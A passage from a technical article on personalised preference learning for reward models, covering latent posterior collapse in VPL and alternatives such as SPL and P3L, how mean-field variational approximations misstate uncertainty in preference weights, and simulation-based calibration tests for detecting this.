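3. Once the decoder ignores z, changing μ or σ no longer affects the likelihood. The encoder then learns only from the KL term, which pulls q towards the prior.
4. With q equal to the prior, z contains nothing about the user, so the decoder gains nothing by using it again.

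When the latent stops describing the person, the model becomes an ordinary reward model with a random input that has no effect on the reward. Every user gets the same reward for the same response, and a minority's preferences are treated as noise.

Kim and Kim compared VPL with their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), on four types of simulated user. Each type chooses by GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Kim and Kim used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained each version three times. To detect collapse, they counted active units, which are entries of z whose mean μ_k has a variance above 0.005 across the evaluation data.

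| Model | KL weight | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 56.9% | 0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| 3B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| 3B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 77% |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 57.3% | 0% | 61.9% | 94% |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 57.2% | 0% | 62.5% | 86% |

A plain Bradley–Terry reward model with no latent scored 57.1% and 57.4% with the two Llama models, so VPL's latent added nothing.

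The latent can collapse even when the KL weight is this small. If all 1,024 entries had means of ±0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, the KL divergence would be about 454 nats, and a weight of 3×10⁻⁶ would reduce that to a penalty of 0.0014. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62% would improve the average log-likelihood by roughly 0.02 nats, assuming the model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. Because that gain is larger than the penalty, the collapsed model probably isn't the best solution to VPL's objective, but one where training gets stuck.

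Once the decoder ignores z, the KL term is the only influence left on the encoder's output, however small its weight. Kim and Kim used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so even a very small KL gradient can move the encoder at close to normal speed. Lowering the KL weight is therefore not a reliable fix. On a simpler dataset with two types of user, VPL had no active units at a KL weight of 3×10⁻⁷, but about 90% of its units were active at 3×10⁻⁶.

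### What swapping the answers adds

SPL creates a fictitious opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. It then changes VPL in three ways. First, a guidance loss pushes the μ of the user and the μ of their opposite in opposite directions, while keeping their log-variances similar. Second, a normalising flow, a series of invertible transformations, reshapes the Gaussian draw so that z can follow a more flexible distribution. The flow shifts the draw using the parts of the encoder's output that reverse when the responses are swapped, and rescales it using the parts that stay the same. Third, the decoder uses the resulting z to rescale and shift the embedding of each response, which gives z a more direct influence on the reward.

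The flow seems to matter most. With the 8B model, the guidance loss alone left no active units and gave an accuracy of 57.2%. The flow alone reached 59.1%, and the flow with the new decoder reached 62.1%. Adding the guidance loss to that combination raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. With the 3B model, however, removing the guidance loss cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. SPL's accuracy on the 3B model was still 61.4% when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels.

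The simulated users limit what these results show about people. Each user cares about a single quality, so each user's preference weights are at a corner of the simplex. A method could learn to sort these users into four groups without being able to estimate the weights of someone who cares twice as much about honesty as about helpfulness.

### Checking whether the latent is in use

Zero active units is a clear warning, but a high count doesn't prove that the latent is useful. At 3×10⁻⁶ on the two-type dataset, VPL had 88% active units with the 3B model and 91% with the 8B model, yet its accuracy was within about 0.1 points of plain Bradley–Terry in both cases. This may be because μ varied with the topics of the comparisons, not with the user's choices.

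The swap test can separate the two. The analyst runs the encoder on a user's comparisons, then on the same comparisons with every choice reversed. The topics don't change, so any difference in the output comes from the choices. Kim and Kim ran this test on a simple pet dataset, where users disagree about cats and dogs. In a collapsed run, reversing the choices eventually had no effect on μ or σ. In a healthy run, μ roughly changed sign and σ stayed almost the same.

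The swap test also works for preference weights, but an exact change of sign is the right target only with two objectives. Suppose someone has weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Giving up one point of objective 1 for one point of objective 2 lowers their utility by 0.7. Reversing the sign of the latent gives weights of about (0.06, 0.47, 0.47), under which the same trade raises utility by 0.41, not 0.7. No valid weights can exactly reverse all of this person's trade-offs, because ω₂ and ω₃ would each have to exceed ω₁ by 0.7 and would then add up to more than one. An analyst can check that μ changes, but a loss that enforces an exact sign reversal could distort the estimates.

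A more direct check is whether z improves predictions. Kim and Kim replaced each user's z with a random draw from the prior and measured the change in log-likelihood. The change was negligible for VPL but persisted for SPL. Giving the decoder another user's latent is a similar test that also shows whether the latent describes this particular user or just improves the model for everyone.

### A wide q with one shared answer

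The predictions of a collapsed model don't reflect the uncertainty in q, even though q looks cautious because it is as uncertain as the prior. Suppose 60% of users always prefer detailed responses and 40% always prefer short ones. A collapsed model gives everyone a 60% chance of choosing the detailed response. This is calibrated across the population, since 60% of users do choose it. But even if a user has picked the short response eight times out of eight, the model still gives that user a 60% chance of choosing the detailed one.

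If the system draws 1,000 latents for this user, the decoder returns the same reward for a given response every time. σ then indicates that the system knows nothing about the user, while the lack of spread in the rewards indicates that it is certain. Neither quantity measures how uncertain the system should be. Asking more questions won't help, because the answers no longer change q. Poddar and colleagues select questions by how much information the answers should give about z, which halved the number of questions needed in simulated control tasks. After collapse, no answer gives any information about z, so the method has no basis for preferring one question over another.

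Coverage alone may not reveal posterior collapse in a model of weights. If people's weights follow the prior, a q that has collapsed to the prior is calibrated, even though the system has learned nothing from anyone's answers.

If the latent stays active, a tiny KL weight makes the posterior far too narrow. Kim and Kim's objective averages the log-likelihood over a user's comparisons, so with eight comparisons, a KL weight of 1/8 would give the ordinary ELBO. At a weight of 3×10⁻⁶, each comparison counts as if it had been observed about 42,000 times. Suppose a single latent z has a standard normal prior, the reward gap equals z, and all eight choices are close. The correct posterior standard deviation is then about 0.58, but optimising the objective gives about 0.0035.

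σ has no fixed scale. If the encoder halves μ and σ and the decoder doubles its response to z, every prediction stays the same and only the tiny KL term changes. Poddar and colleagues list a KL weight of 0.0 for their UltraFeedback experiments with helpfulness and honesty. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective rewards a larger σ, and noise in z usually lowers the expected log-likelihood. Training therefore pushes σ towards zero, even for users who have given little evidence. Kim and Kim raise and lower the KL weight in cycles of 10,000 steps, so the final σ may depend on when training stops. An analyst can't treat σ as the standard deviation of a posterior in either case.

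### Refining the estimate for one user

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to survey answers and uses the result to personalise a language model. Its latent has 32 entries. It adds SPL's guidance loss and "free bits", which waive a small amount of the KL penalty on μ so that the encoder can store some information without being penalised. In a search over 15 combinations of settings, six runs still collapsed. All three runs with 32 entries succeeded, but three is too few to show that 32 is a safe choice.

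After the encoder produces μ, VISTA improves it with 100 gradient steps on the user's own answers, while a penalty keeps the result close to the starting point. This corrects some of the error from using one encoder for everyone. In a test on 848 people from the United States and Britain who had answered the World Values Survey, VISTA's value model correctly predicted 78.9% of unseen answers using each person's own latent. Accuracy fell to 72.7% with a neutral latent and to 70.2% with someone else's. So a latent can describe real people, at least when each has answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion and politics. Using a person's own latent helped much less on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world. With 18 answers about each person's beliefs as evidence, accuracy was 63.2% with their own latent and 61.2% with someone else's.

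The refinement changes only μ. σ still comes from the encoder, so it describes the uncertainty around an estimate that VISTA has since replaced. Xu and colleagues also multiply the part of the KL term that controls σ by an extra factor of around 10⁻³, so σ is less closely tied to the width of a posterior. They still use the encoder's σ to choose questions. On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after about eight of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from a full set of answers. But they tuned the stopping threshold on other respondents, so σ can be useful there even if it is too large or too small. The step that personalises the language model uses only μ.

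### Borrowing a prior from other users

Collapse is more likely when each user has little data, because the KL penalty can then outweigh the likelihood. Koo, Kim and colleagues study this problem in federated learning, where the comparisons stay on each user's device (*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, 2026). They replace the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of other users' posteriors. Each device learns which other users to give more weight through a Gumbel-softmax, a softmax with random noise that makes near-discrete choices trainable. A second loss pulls each user's latent towards one of two prototypes, which start at right angles to each other.

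In the experiments, half the users had only helpfulness comparisons and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. With ten users and Gemma-2B, the new method won 73% of helpfulness comparisons against a frozen baseline, and VPL with a standard normal prior won 67%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons. In a separate test with 20 users, the new method won 63% on users absent from training, and VPL won 49%.

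Plots of the latents show two well-separated groups, partly because the method uses two prototypes and a loss that pulls users towards them. The two halves of the data also involve different kinds of conversation, so the encoder may have separated users by topic. Standard VPL's latents looked collapsed in the same plots, but it scored more than ten points higher on helpfulness than methods with a single shared reward. Either the collapse was only partial or much of VPL's advantage came from something other than the latent.

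With a mixture prior, a q that matches the prior describes a user who resembles certain other users, rather than one about whom the system has no information. If those users' posteriors are too narrow, the prior will be too. Each device sets its mixture weights by minimising the KL term, so a user's own data help determine the prior as well as the posterior. Koo and colleagues also cap the variance to stop the encoder from matching the prior by inflating σ. The cap may prevent collapse, but it also prevents q from representing high uncertainty when a user has given almost no evidence.

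### Learning without knowing who answered

VPL has to know which comparisons came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement with Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), which they apply to simulated driving and robot control. They also observed VPL collapsing in tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

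P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected behaviour from that of the preferred one in every comparison. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps both signs of each direction, so it can represent people with opposing preferences. For a new user, it computes how well each direction i predicts the user's answers and sets

k_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

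where ℓ_i is the average log-likelihood of the answers under direction i. These k_i are non-negative and sum to one, so they are preference weights over learned directions. The formula always uses the answers, and no decoder can learn to ignore them. However, the directions of greatest variation may reflect differences between the behaviours on offer, not disagreements between people.

P3L gives a single weight vector with no posterior around it, and because its formula averages log-likelihoods, the weights don't show how much evidence they are based on. If two directions have average log-likelihoods of −0.3 and −1.2, the first gets a weight of 0.71 whether the person has given five answers or fifty. A system that has only these weights therefore can't distinguish a new user from one with a long history. If exactly one direction were correct and both were equally plausible at the start, Bayes'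 rule would add the log-likelihoods instead, and the first direction would have a probability of 0.9999 after ten answers with the same averages. That probability would measure uncertainty about which single direction is correct, but not about how a person combines several.

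## How the Gaussian approximation misstates uncertainty

A latent that describes the person can still have the wrong uncertainty, because a Gaussian with independent entries is simpler than the exact posterior. Even when the likelihood and prior are right, the KL weight is 1 and the optimiser finds the best q for each person, this approximation tends to make intervals too wide for trade-offs that the questions covered. It can also make them far too narrow for trade-offs that the questions left out.

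### The best fit with independent entries

The error has a simple formula when the exact posterior over the latent z is Gaussian. Posteriors from choices are only roughly Gaussian, but they get closer to Gaussian as answers accumulate. Let m be the posterior mean and Λ the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The standard normal prior contributes the identity matrix I to Λ. Each answer adds a multiple of ggᵀ, where g lists how fast the log-odds of that answer change with each entry of z. The entries of g sum to zero because adding the same constant to every entry of z leaves the weights unchanged.

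For q = N(μ, diag(σ²)), the divergence that variational inference minimises is

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [(μ − m)ᵀΛ(μ − m) + Σ_k (Λ_kk σ_k² − log σ_k²)] + constant

The first term is smallest at μ = m, so the fitted centre is correct. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_k² to zero gives Λ_kk − 1/σ_k² = 0, and therefore

σ_k² = 1/Λ_kk

This is the variance that z_k would have if all the other entries were known. The true marginal variance also includes the spread that comes from not knowing them:

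Var(z_k) = 1/Λ_kk + Var(E[z_k | other entries])

The second term is never negative, so mean-field never overstates the variance of an entry when the posterior is Gaussian. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove this and show that at least one variance is too small whenever the entries are correlated. In their tests on non-Gaussian posteriors, mean-field understated the variances on average but not in every case.

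### Two objectives: intervals that are too wide

Preference weights depend on contrasts, and a contrast can have too much variance even when each of its entries has too little. With two objectives, every answer is about z₁ − z₂, so the precision matrix is

Λ = I + c [1, −1; −1, 1]

where c measures how much the answers reveal. The exact variance of the contrast is 2/(1 + 2c). Mean-field gives each entry a variance of 1/(1 + c), which makes the contrast's variance 2/(1 + c). The overstatement is the ratio of the two:

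(1 + 2c) / (1 + c)

This is 1 when the person has answered nothing, and it approaches 2 as evidence accumulates.

In the earlier example, a person with β = 2 accepted 64 of 100 one-for-one swaps. With a standard normal prior, c is about 19. The exact variance of each entry is about 0.51, and mean-field reports 0.05, a tenth of that. But mean-field nearly doubles the variance of the contrast, from 0.05 to 0.10. The two entries are strongly correlated under the exact posterior because neither the answers nor the weights depend on their common shift, which cancels when one entry is subtracted from the other. Under q the entries are independent, so their variances add. The 95% interval for ω₂ should run from about 0.53 to 0.73, but mean-field gives 0.49 to 0.77. The wider interval includes equal weights, so a system might ask this person more questions than it needs to. Fitting a single Gaussian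 to the contrast avoids the error because it leaves only one variable, with no correlation to ignore.

The overstatement shrinks as the number of objectives grows if the evidence covers all contrasts equally well. It is then at most a factor of d/(d − 1) for d objectives, which is 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. Margossian and Saul analyse a posterior of this shape, in which every pair of entries has the same correlation. With 64 entries, variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5, mean-field cuts each variance to 0.51 but gives a contrast a variance of 1.02 instead of 1.00. So for preference weights, a large error in every σ_k can be almost harmless.

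### Three objectives: a trade-off that nobody asked about

The harmful case arises when the questions cover some contrasts and not others. Suppose a courier company asks someone forty questions about safety (objective 1) against equal parts of cost (objective 2) and speed (objective 3). Each question offers one point of safety for half a point of cost and half a point of speed. With β = 6 and weights close to equal, each answer adds about hhᵀ to the precision matrix, where h = (1, −½, −½). After forty answers it is

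Λ = I + 40hhᵀ = [41, −20, −20; −20, 11, 10; −20, 10, 11]

The answers contain no information about the relative weight of cost and speed. Raising z₂ and lowering z₃ by the same small amount leaves the safety weight, and so the probability of every answer, almost unchanged. The contrast z₂ − z₃ should therefore keep its prior standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. But mean-field sets the variances of z₂ and z₃ to the reciprocals of their diagonal entries in Λ, which are both 1/11, so it reports a standard deviation of √(2/11), or 0.43.

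| Combination of entries | Correct standard deviation | Mean-field | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2, the trade-off in the questions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| z₂ − z₃, never tested | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃, no effect on the weights | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The 95% range for the ratio ω₂/ω₃ should be about 0.06 to 16, wide enough to include both someone who cares about almost nothing but price and someone who only wants fast delivery. Mean-field gives 0.43 to 2.3, which would miss the true ratio more often than not. Treating the posterior as Gaussian causes little of this error. With the softmax kept, the correct standard deviation is about 1.3 and the range is roughly 0.07 to 14.

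Mean-field treats the entries as independent, so it can't represent cost and speed moving in opposite directions. It therefore limits z₂ and z₃ each to the small range that the answers would allow if the other were fixed.

This could easily lead to a bad decision. Suppose the company considers a service that gives up one point on cost to gain three on speed. The change is bad for this customer if ω₂ is more than three times ω₃. The correct probability of that is 22%, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.5%.

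More questions of the same kind make the error worse. After 400 answers, the mean-field range for ω₂/ω₃ is 0.76 to 1.32. The approximation now assigns high probability to cost and speed mattering about equally to the person, even though they have never had to choose between the two.

No other choice of σ would give both contrasts the correct variance. To give z₂ − z₃ its correct variance of 2, σ₂² and σ₃² would have to add up to 2. The tested contrast would then have a variance of at least a quarter of that, or 0.5, about 20 times the correct value. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves general trade-offs of this kind. For example, an independent q that matches the precision of each entry of a correlated Gaussian must understate at least one variance. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix avoids the problem, since it can match Λ exactly.

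### How large the two errors can get

The ratios in the table average exactly 1. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this holds for any Gaussian posterior, provided the ratios are taken along the posterior's principal directions, as they are in the table. So if mean-field understates the variance in some of these directions, it must overstate it in others.

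No ratio is negative, so with d objectives none can exceed d. Mean-field can therefore overstate the variance in a principal direction by at most a factor of d, but it can understate it by any factor, as the example with 400 answers suggests.

Mean-field can also seriously overstate uncertainty when there are many objectives. Suppose there are 100 objectives and every question trades the same 50 against the other 50. If the forty answers should reduce the variance of that trade-off from 1 to 0.024, mean-field reduces it only to 0.71, because it spreads the evidence over 100 entries. Odgers and colleagues construct a similar case in which, as the number of dimensions grows, mean-field fails to reduce the predictive variance below the prior's at all.

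Their main theorem concerns linear regression with independent, equally wide priors on the coefficients. On average, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact posterior's for new cases distributed like the training data, and no larger for cases spread evenly over all directions. The same pattern should hold approximately for choices when the posterior is close to Gaussian. If so, an analyst who checks the model only on questions like those already asked will probably find it cautious, and will miss its overconfidence on other questions.

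### When two kinds of preference fit

A full covariance matrix doesn't help if the exact posterior has two separate peaks. Bradley–Terry answers about linear utilities rarely create separate peaks, because their log-likelihood has none over the weights, but a prior learned from other people can. Suppose past customers fall into two equally common groups. The contrast between cost and speed is close to 2 in one group and close to −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. If a new customer has answered only questions that both groups would answer alike, the posterior still has two equal peaks.

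The fitted Gaussian can then cover either one group or both. A Gaussian matched to one group has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the exact posterior. The best Gaussian centred between the groups has a standard deviation of about 1.7 and a divergence of about 1.87 nats, so variational inference returns the one-group fit.

This result follows from the order of the distributions in KL(q ‖ p), which averages log(q/p) over draws from q. Regions where q has almost no probability add almost nothing to the average, however much probability the exact posterior has there. Where q has probability and the exact posterior has almost none, the logarithm is large. Midway between the groups, for example, the wide Gaussian's density is more than 800 times the exact posterior's. Odgers and colleagues call the method "mode-fitting" for this reason.

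For the new customer, the fitted 95% interval for the cost weight would run from 0.73 to 0.95 if q converged to the first group, and from 0.05 to 0.27 if it converged to the second. The starting values and random draws determine which group that is. Either way, the system would be confident about the customer's group without any evidence for it. Two fits from different starting points might reveal the problem, but only if they converged to different groups.

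Separate peaks don't always have this effect. If the groups were centred at −1 and 1, a Gaussian covering both would have a divergence of only about 0.23, lower than that of a Gaussian covering just one, so variational inference would cover both. When the groups are unequal, fitting q to a group with probability P gives a divergence of log(1/P), which is lower for the larger group. But q might still settle on the smaller group if training starts near it.

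### What an encoder adds

An amortised encoder uses one network for everyone, so the shortfall of its ELBO has two parts:

log p(D) − ELBO(encoder) = [log p(D) − ELBO(best q)] + [ELBO(best q) − ELBO(encoder)]

The first bracket is the error discussed so far, which comes from the family of distributions. The second is the amortisation gap, the loss from using the encoder's output instead of fitting q to this person.

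In the KL formula for a Gaussian posterior, the error in the centre appears only in (μ − m)ᵀΛ(μ − m). This term doesn't contain σ, so training doesn't widen the interval to allow for an encoder that often gets the centre wrong. Suppose the correct posterior standard deviation of a contrast is 0.10, and the encoder's estimate of the centre has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The ELBO is still highest when the reported standard deviation is 0.10, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time.

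Encoders also tend to give too small a σ to people they can't distinguish. Suppose half the users have answered many questions, so their correct variance is 0.1, and half have answered few, so theirs is 1. An encoder that averages the answers without counting them might have to give both groups the same σ. The best shared value is found by averaging the precisions, not the variances:

1/σ² = ½(1/0.1 + 1/1) = 5.5

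This gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct values are 0.32 and 1.00, so the intervals for users about whom the system has the least information are less than half as wide as they should be.

In *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026) compared an amortised encoder with two methods that handle each group of shoppers separately. In their simulation of an ordinary mixed logit model with 10,000 groups, the encoder's ELBO was about 0.43 nats per group below that of their own method. In a more complex model, where people first choose a category and then an option within it, the difference was 3.2 nats.

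These differences don't isolate the amortisation gap, because the two methods also use different families of distributions. All of the encoder's large runs ended at exactly 10,000 steps, so training may have stopped at a step limit before it converged. In two of the three large simulations, the encoder had a higher ELBO than the other separate method, although the priors differed. Sharing a network may therefore reduce accuracy less than a poor choice of family does.

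### Evidence from choice models

In studies of consumer choice, researchers can test the approximation directly by running Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) on the same data and treating its output as close to the exact posterior. Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2022), in *Fast variational Bayes methods for multinomial probit models*, simulated 10,000 people who each made two choices from eleven options. Their variational means were close to the MCMC means, but the standard deviations tended to be too small. Their q was a Gaussian that allowed some correlation between parameters, but this wasn't enough to remove the error.

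Despite this, the estimated choice probabilities were almost identical to those from MCMC. The average log-probability of unseen choices was −2.111 for the variational method and −2.110 for MCMC on the first choice, and −1.961 for both on the second. The variational fit took 0.77 hours and MCMC took 6.1 hours. Versions that used a small sample of the data at each step didn't appear to understate the standard deviations, but their means were slightly further from the MCMC means. The extra noise in those fits may have offset the shrinkage in the standard deviations by accident.

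Predictions can be this accurate because they barely depend on the standard deviation once it is small. Suppose one option leads another by 1 unit of utility under a logit model, and the lead has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2. The predicted probability of choosing the better option is 72.93%. Halving the standard deviation changes that to 73.06%. Detecting the difference would take a huge number of choices, yet every interval for the lead would be half as wide as it should be. Westling and McCormick (2019) point out in *Beyond prediction* that scientists can check a variational method's predictions on held-out data, but need to know the properties of the estimator before they can interpret its parameters or their uncertainty.

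Variational inference also predicts well in mixed logit studies. *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models* (2019) reports that most variational methods matched MCMC at prediction and parameter recovery. The exceptions used a bound based on a modified form of Jensen's inequality. One variational method was up to 16 times faster than MCMC. In simulations with 250 or 1,000 people, Krueger and colleagues found that the prediction errors of variational inference and MCMC differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The methods differed more in how well they recovered the variation among one person's choices, especially with 250 people.

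Zhang and colleagues measured how well each method recovers the differences between groups, using the average variance in utility those differences produce. In the smaller of two simulations, 100 groups each made 100 choices from four options. The mean-field method treats the population's parameters as independent of each group's tastes, but allows correlations within the population's parameters and within each group's tastes.

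| Method | 100 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| MCMC | 20.7 | not run |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, under two priors | 18.1 and 20.7 | 11.0 and 10.9 |
| Amortised encoder | 20.9 | 10.5 |
| Blockwise mean-field | 15.3 | 9.9 |

In the smaller simulation, MCMC is the better benchmark for the approximation, since 100 groups may not be typical of the population. Mean-field's estimate of the variance between people is 26% below MCMC's. This error also affects estimates for individuals, because the fitted population serves as the prior for the next person. A prior with too little variance pulls that person's estimate too far towards the average and makes the interval around it too narrow. The effect is largest for people who have answered few questions.

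None of the methods was reliable in every model. When shoppers could also buy bundles of products, mean-field understated the posterior uncertainty, and the encoder substantially understated the differences between groups. In the model with categories, Zhang and colleagues' own method understated those differences by about 29%, while the other two captured them well. Yet their method had the highest ELBO in the large version of that simulation. A higher ELBO means a smaller KL divergence when the model and prior are the same, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any particular variance. In the earlier example with 64 equally correlated entries, mean-field halves every variance, but the total KL divergence is only 1.6 nats.

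A Gaussian can also have the wrong shape. *Variational inference for hierarchical models with conditional scale and skewness corrections* (Kock, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares several approximations with MCMC, using a survey in which 198 people each chose between three kinds of parking in eight scenarios. For the variances and correlations of people's tastes, a Gaussian that allowed tastes to correlate with the population's parameters did not capture the shape of the posterior very well. Approximations that could be skewed, and whose spread could vary with the population's parameters, came closer.

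The skewness matters for preference weights because answers often rule out low values more firmly than high ones, or the reverse. If someone always picks the safer option, the answers are strong evidence against a low safety weight but don't show whether the weight is high or very high. A symmetric interval for the contrast then tends to extend too far down and not far enough up.

Collecting data from more people may not remove these errors. Westling and McCormick study variational estimates of a population's parameters when the number of people grows but each person supplies only a limited amount of data. Under certain conditions the estimates converge to a fixed value, but depending on the model and the approximation, that value may not be the true one. A service with millions of users and a few answers from each is in this situation. Its population estimate, which would be the starting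 point for every new user, could become extremely precise and still be wrong.

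## Testing whether the posterior is calibrated

The Gaussian formulas show which contrasts mean-field gets wrong in simple cases, but real posteriors are only roughly Gaussian, and an encoder adds its own errors. An analyst can measure the combined error by simulating people with known weights and checking where those weights fall in the fitted posteriors.

### Simulating people with known weights

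Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, call this method simulation-based calibration (SBC). It works for any inference method that can produce draws from its posterior. Take the courier company from the previous section, which asked forty questions about safety against equal parts of cost and speed. To test the contrast between cost and speed, the analyst does the following:

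1. Draw a latent z from the prior N(0, I). Its contrast z₂ − z₃ is the true one for this simulated person.
2. Turn z into weights with the softmax, and draw forty answers from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 6.
3. Fit q to those answers.
4. Draw 99 latents from q and compute z₂ − z₃ for each.
5. Count how many of the 99 contrasts are smaller than the true one. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
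6. Repeat for 200 simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If q is the exact posterior, then given the answers, the true contrast and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true contrast is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 runs per histogram bar, or about 200 runs for ten bars.

Testing on one simulated person gives only weak evidence about calibration, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, and faulty code that makes every interval far too wide would appear to pass.

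Step 3 should copy the live system exactly, including its stopping rule. If the system chooses each question based on earlier answers, the simulation has to do the same. The 200 fits can run in parallel, and an amortised encoder needs only one pass for each.

The analyst should rank contrasts such as z₂ − z₃, not single entries of z. In the courier example, the 95% interval for z₁ covers the true value only about 40% of the time, mostly because mean-field understates the uncertainty in a shift common to all the entries, which doesn't affect the weights. Single entries can also pass when contrasts fail. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) tested a posterior that gave each of two parameters the right distribution but made them independent, when their correlation should have been 0.8. Each parameter passed, but their sum and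 difference failed fairly quickly. The paper also proves that a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change the result, so ranking the ratio ω₂/ω₃ is the same as ranking z₂ − z₃.

### Reading the histogram

A U shape means the true value is too often near the edge of the draws or outside them, so the posterior is too narrow on average. A hump in the middle means the posterior is too wide. The courier example gives both shapes if every answer carries the same information, as in its Gaussian version. With 200 runs and ten bars, each bar should contain about 20 people. For cost against speed, which the questions never tested, the two outer bars contain about 70 each. For safety against cost and speed, those bars contain about three each.

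A slope in the histogram indicates bias. If the bars rise to the right, the true value usually exceeds the draws, so q underestimates the contrast. Talts and colleagues tested automatic variational inference on a simple linear regression, using 10,000 simulated datasets, and found strong bias. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, passed the same test.

Bias can also produce a U-shaped rank histogram. If q pulls every contrast too far towards zero, people with positive contrasts get high ranks and people with negative ones get low ranks, and the two slopes combine into a U. To distinguish this bias from a q that is too narrow, the analyst can reverse the sign of the contrast whenever its fitted mean is negative, so that the bias appears as a slope. Modrák and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment is valid, because the exact posterior passes the calibration check for any quantity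 computed from the parameters and the data.

A U-shaped rank histogram can have causes other than a poor approximation. Talts and colleagues got one with accurate computation when they simulated a coefficient from a prior ten times as wide as the one they used for fitting. Correlated MCMC draws also cause spikes at the edges, so the analyst has to thin the chain first. Draws from q are independent and don't need thinning.

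### Coverage at several levels

The analyst can use the same runs to estimate coverage by checking, for each simulated person, whether the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals contain the true contrast. If the real coverage is c, the standard error of the estimate from N runs is √(c(1 − c)/N). With 200 runs, that is about 1.5 percentage points at 95% and 3.5 at 50%, so an observed coverage of 93% for the 95% interval could easily be sampling error. Reliably detecting a two-point shortfall from 95% takes about 2,000 runs.

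In the courier example, the nominal 95% interval for z₂ − z₃ covers the true value about 45% of the time. Averaging over different contrasts can hide this. Suppose the analyst picks contrasts from a log of past decisions, nine-tenths of which set safety against the other two objectives:

| Stated level | Safety against the rest | Cost against speed | Pooled, nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 16% | 69% |
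| 80% | 97% | 30% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 45% | 94% |

The pooled figure at 95% looks almost perfect, and the other two suggest that the intervals are too wide. Only the separate columns show that the intervals for cost against speed are badly overconfident.

Averaging coverage over people also hides differences between them. In the courier example, q gives everyone the same interval for the ratio ω₂/ω₃, from 0.43 to 2.3. This interval contains the true ratio for the 45% of simulated people who care about cost and speed to a similar degree, and misses it for everyone else. Even the exact posterior always misses the 5% of people with the most lopsided ratios, so it fails the stricter standard that Liu and colleagues recommend. An analyst who worries about particular kinds of people, such as those who care almost entirely about price, should fix the weights to match those people and measure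 coverage for them separately.

Splitting the results by how many questions each person has answered is also useful. In the earlier example, where the encoder gave everyone the same σ, nominal 95% intervals contain the true weight 99% of the time for people who have answered many questions and 60% of the time for people who have answered few. Modrák and colleagues caution that splitting the results into many small subgroups leaves few runs in each and produces false alarms, so it is best to choose the split in advance.

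### A posterior that ignores the answers

A q that returns the prior has perfect coverage and flat histograms. Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can still detect this failure, which researchers long believed impossible, if the analyst also ranks a quantity that depends on the data. They recommend the likelihood. In step 5, the analyst computes the probability of the simulated answers under the true weights and under each draw from q. If q ignores the answers and returns the prior, the answers are usually more probable under the true weights than under q's draws, so most of the ranks are high. In their example, this was obvious after a handful of simulations. For an encoder, the swap test described earlier gives a second check.

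The joint likelihood of all the answers can fail to reveal that the posterior ignores one of them. In one experiment, the posterior ignored one of 20 observations. The joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, while the likelihood of the ignored observation revealed the problem fairly quickly. An encoder that reads only a limited history may drop the oldest answer, so the analyst could rank the likelihood of that answer.

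Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. Between two calibrated posteriors, the sharper one is more useful, but sharpness alone would reward overconfidence. The log score combines sharpness and calibration in one number. It is the average of log q at the true value, so it rewards a narrow posterior in the right place and heavily penalises one in the wrong place. Here are both measures for the courier example, with the 95% interval given as a distance either side of the centre:

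| Contrast | Posterior | Coverage | 95% interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against the rest | Prior | 95% | ±2.40 | −1.62 |
| | Mean-field | 99.9% | ±0.52 | 0.24 |
| | Exact | 95% | ±0.31 | 0.43 |
| Cost against speed | Prior | 95% | ±2.77 | −1.77 |
| | Mean-field | 45% | ±0.84 | −5.57 |
| | Exact | 95% | ±2.77 | −1.77 |

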